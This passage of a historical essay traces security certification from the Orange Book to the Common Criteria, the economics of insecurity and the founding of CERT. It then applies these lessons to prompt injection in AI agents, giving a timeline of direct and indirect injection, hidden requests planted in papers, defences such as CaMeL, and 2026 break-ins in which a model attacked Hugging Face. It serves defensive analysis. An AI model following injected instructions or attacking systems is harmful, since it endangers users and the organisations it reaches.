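### Grading computers

The US government tried to shorten such waits by grading computers, so that buyers could ask for a level of security without being experts. The Defense Department's computer security centre, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), published the grading criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. The department reissued them as a military standard in December 1985. The last column of the table totals Lipner's yearly figures for completed evaluations, some of which covered new versions of the same product.

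| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that fail to reach a higher class | – |
| C1 | Users can control who opens their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does and clears storage before reusing it | 32 |
| B1 | The system labels data by secrecy and enforces rules like Bell and LaPadula's | 28 |
| B2 | The design follows a formal statement of the security rules | 6 |
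| B3 | A small reference monitor checks every access | 5 |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with mathematical proof that the design follows the rules | 4 |

Even A1 required proof only of the design, not of the finished program. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) quotes two specialists in automated proof who called this a "travesty". Another researcher, Peter Neumann, defended the requirement, arguing that proving a program correct is useless if its specification is wrong. He added that by the time evaluators finished with a product, its maker would be three or four versions ahead.

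The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels". They expected manufacturers to start at C2, move quickly to B1 and then build the more secure systems that the military wanted. But some manufacturers had trouble even with the lower classes. IBM's security software RACF received only a C1 in 1984, apparently because new files could contain data from deleted ones. In 1967, Ware had pointed out the same problem with reused tapes. IBM's engineers knew the remedy but thought it would slow the system too much.

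### Ratings for machines that stood alone

Marvin Schaefer, who worked at the centre, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers. In 1987 the centre published the Red Book, an extension for networks. Part of it treated a network as a single product, although most networks combined equipment from many suppliers. The book's rules for joining rated products into a secure whole had "not proven to be very useful", according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991).

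The Council found that none of the computers rated by then included network software in the evaluated version, although many buyers would connect them to networks. Adding that software could void the rating and introduce code that nobody had checked. The problem persisted until at least 1996, when Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to a machine with no network connection and its floppy drives disabled, as MacKenzie and Pottinger note.

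Evaluation was also slow. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the Council's report, put the centre's output at about five evaluations a year in 1990. A member of the centre's staff told the Council that it did not speed things up. Many evaluators had little experience of complex systems, and manufacturers often submitted products late in development, so a product's rating might arrive after a newer model had replaced it.

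Evaluators and manufacturers also argued about what the rules meant. Their online forum collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. Evaluators began to demand detailed design documents even for C2 products, and manufacturers hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not use.

Few customers insisted on a rating. The Council examined 30 government requests for bids from 1989, and only 13 required access controls. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no available product met it. Businesses, which worried more about accurate records than about secrecy, had little use for the classes above C2. An experiment at the Naval Research Laboratory showed that a system based on Bell and LaPadula's rules was almost unusable even for military email.

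In 1987 the government told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems by 1992. This probably increased the number of evaluations, which peaked at 17 in 1994, but most were at C2 or B1. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book in 1999. By then, independent researchers were finding flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better than others.

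Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, partly because it diverted researchers into work that customers never used. Most major manufacturers did add the logins, file permissions and audit records that its C2 class required, but nobody knows whether they would have done so without the Orange Book.

### What a certificate leaves out

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) compares later certification schemes for bank equipment with the advice in the Ware report. Ware's task force wanted systems inspected by experts acting for the organisation responsible for them. Under the Common Criteria, the manufacturer chooses and pays the testing laboratory, so a laboratory that asks hard questions may lose business. A government body can withdraw a laboratory's licence, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where this had happened.

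They also found that a certified part could fail to protect its secrets when combined with an uncertified one. The IBM 4758, a device that stored banks' encryption keys, had the highest security rating for its hardware, but the rating did not cover the banking software that ran on it. That software was supposed to release a long key only after encrypting it with another long key. An attacker could have the device create two short keys, then work out each one by trial and error and join them into a long key. The device would then release its secret keys in a form that the attacker could read.

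Ware's task force had proposed three kinds of certification. The first covered a product's design, the second covered each installation, including its staff and procedures, and the third repeated the checks periodically. The Orange Book and the Common Criteria provided only the first. Similarly, tests of a language model provide little information about an agent that a company has connected to its own mailbox and tools, and their results may not apply after the developer replaces the model.

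### Who pays, and who is first

Ross Anderson, the third of these researchers (not the James Anderson of the 1972 panel), had already offered a broader explanation in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weakness does. Problems are likely when the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers if it fails.

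His main example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

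The same reasoning applied to the attacks in 2000 that flooded websites with traffic from many hijacked computers. An owner might pay $100 to protect a computer, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon. The economist Hal Varian proposed charging the cost of such attacks to the networks that the traffic came from, which could then put pressure on their users.

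Ross Anderson's second argument was that software companies gain more by releasing early and fixing flaws later. Software becomes more valuable as more people use it, so the first successful product can take most of the market. A company also has to attract developers, who may avoid a system whose security rules make their work harder.

In 1981 the computer maker Digital Equipment began planning a security kernel for its VAX computers, intended for class A1. A prototype was running by 1984, but outside customers did not begin full tests until late 1989. By then the hardware was old, the product could not connect to an Ethernet network, and customers were moving from time-sharing to workstations. Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

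The argument about speed fits this case well. The Council found that a manufacturer could charge extra for a secure product for only a year or two before customers expected the same security from every manufacturer. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of SCOMP, its A1 system, and its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with a B3 rating.

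The argument about who pays fits less well, because the likely buyers were government agencies with their own secrets to protect, and they did not buy enough. The people choosing computers may not have been the ones who would answer for a leak, but that is a guess. Government export rules had also made the product hard to sell abroad. Lipner, who decided to cancel it, blamed the small market, although some colleagues thought there were enough customers.

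### Two communities and an emergency team

Historians of computing have studied who did the work and who paid for it. Misa has written about the field's beginnings, and Jeffrey Yost has interviewed several of its founders. The research relied on defence money, which made it vulnerable to changes in military budgets. In 1976 the Air Force's plan to rebuild Multics around a security kernel collapsed early in the design phase. Some senior officers had never supported it because they believed industry would solve any problem worth solving.

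MacKenzie and Pottinger describe two security communities with different habits. Specialists in communications security protected messages, mainly with codes. They worked in secret, told manufacturers exactly what to build, and accepted a code if the chance of breaking it was extremely small. The computer security community was younger and more academic. Its members wanted to publish, and many hoped to prove that nobody could break into a system.

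The two groups also competed for control. In 1980 Stephen Walker, a Defense Department official, proposed putting a computer security centre in a civilian agency. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, threatened to go to the president to stop the plan. They agreed on a separate centre inside the NSA, but by 1990 the agency had merged the centre's main work with communications security.

Securing a network required expertise in both encryption and computer security. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, had to encrypt messages and keep users with different clearances apart. Its developers could not find a worked example of how to prove an encryption design, so they limited their proofs to the computer security functions. Specialists in the two fields also disagreed over how much of the design to classify. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

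The response to the Morris worm was much faster. The government's computer security centre held a meeting to review the incident, according to APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center*. William Scherlis, an official at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, proposed a permanent response team. On 14 November 1988, 12 days after Morris released the worm, DARPA agreed to base the team at Carnegie Mellon University.

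Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) dates the public announcement of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to 6 December, although one copy of the press release is dated 13 December. CERT took its first emergency call on the night of the announcement, from a federal laboratory with an intruder in its computers.

CERT could start quickly because it did not require anyone to redesign a product. DARPA (1988) gave it the job of connecting experts, affected users and officials, and helping people find and repair flaws. CERT could not force manufacturers to fix them. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response, emphasises how much this work depended on trust. By 2015 there were 316 similar teams in 69 countries.

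### The same steps for prompt injection

Willison gave prompt injection its name in September 2022, after a public demonstration by Riley Goodside. The table gives the later steps.

| Step | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Direct form named | September 2022 | Willison compares it to SQL injection |
| Indirect form described | February 2023 | Kai Greshake and colleagues publish attacks through web pages and other outside material |
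| Defence by design | 2025 | Researchers publish CaMeL and FIDES |
| Use outside the laboratory | July 2025 | Nikkei reports hidden requests in research papers |
| Control common | Not by late 2026 | Many products still depend on the model to resist |

Four years is shorter than any total delay in the earlier table, so it is too soon to call the response slow. There is little evidence about how many companies use designs such as CaMeL, but the *AgentWorm* study suggests that available controls often go unused.

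The field is again divided. Christodorescu and colleagues write that most research on agent security comes from an AI standpoint and lacks a systems security perspective. They did not count papers to support this claim, and several of them are security specialists with a stake in the argument. Machine-learning researchers often try to train a model to resist attacks and then measure how often it fails, whereas security researchers tend to assume the model will fail and put fixed rules around it. A lack of machine-learning knowledge also leads to mistakes, as when web developers expect prompt injection to have the same fix as SQL injection.

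This divide should be easier to close than the one at the NSA because both sides publish most of their work. Christodorescu's team included people from Google, Meta and several universities. Mackoul (2026) reports in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* that two associations of computing researchers told NIST that academics need closer ties with security staff in industry. The associations also recommended studying earlier leaps in computing for lessons.

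Agents also have more institutions around them than networks did in 1988:

- NIST and its centre CAISI consult on standards and test models, but companies do not have to follow their guidance.
- OWASP and MITRE maintain their threat lists and the CVE catalogue.
- The EU's AI Act has required makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025.
- California passed a law in 2025 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. Its definition concentrates on catastrophic risks, so one user's stolen mailbox would not normally count.

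The 2026 break-ins exposed a weakness in these arrangements, because Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it and some other victims had not noticed an attack. A team that received reports from both AI developers and victims, as CERT did for networks, might sooner match victims with the models that attacked them.

### What could change the delay

Some fixes can now reach users much faster than in 1988, when each customer had to install the version for its own machine. Many agents run on their developer's servers, so the developer can change them for everyone at once. OpenAI did this when it began checking the addresses that ChatGPT connects to.

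Safer default settings could help too, as they did with SQL injection. An agent could, for instance, have no access to saved passwords until its user grants it. Large customers could require such settings in their contracts. They could also make suppliers pay for losses that those settings would have prevented, which would give suppliers the same incentive that American banks had.

Other conditions make a longer delay more likely. One company may make the model, another the agent and a third the MCP server, while a fourth decides what the agent can access. Each can blame the others for a leak. Competition still rewards an early release, as OpenClaw's first weeks showed. Developers also replace models within months, so a certification process as slow as the Orange Book's would mostly rate models that few people still used.

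Adoption also depends on the burden a defence imposes. A parameterised query takes a programmer almost no extra effort, whereas CaMeL makes an agent more expensive to run and somewhat less useful. Suppliers will probably adopt it first for jobs such as payments, where a single mistake is expensive. For agents that have to act on strangers' instructions, better incentives cannot speed up adoption until somebody invents a control that lets them do so safely.
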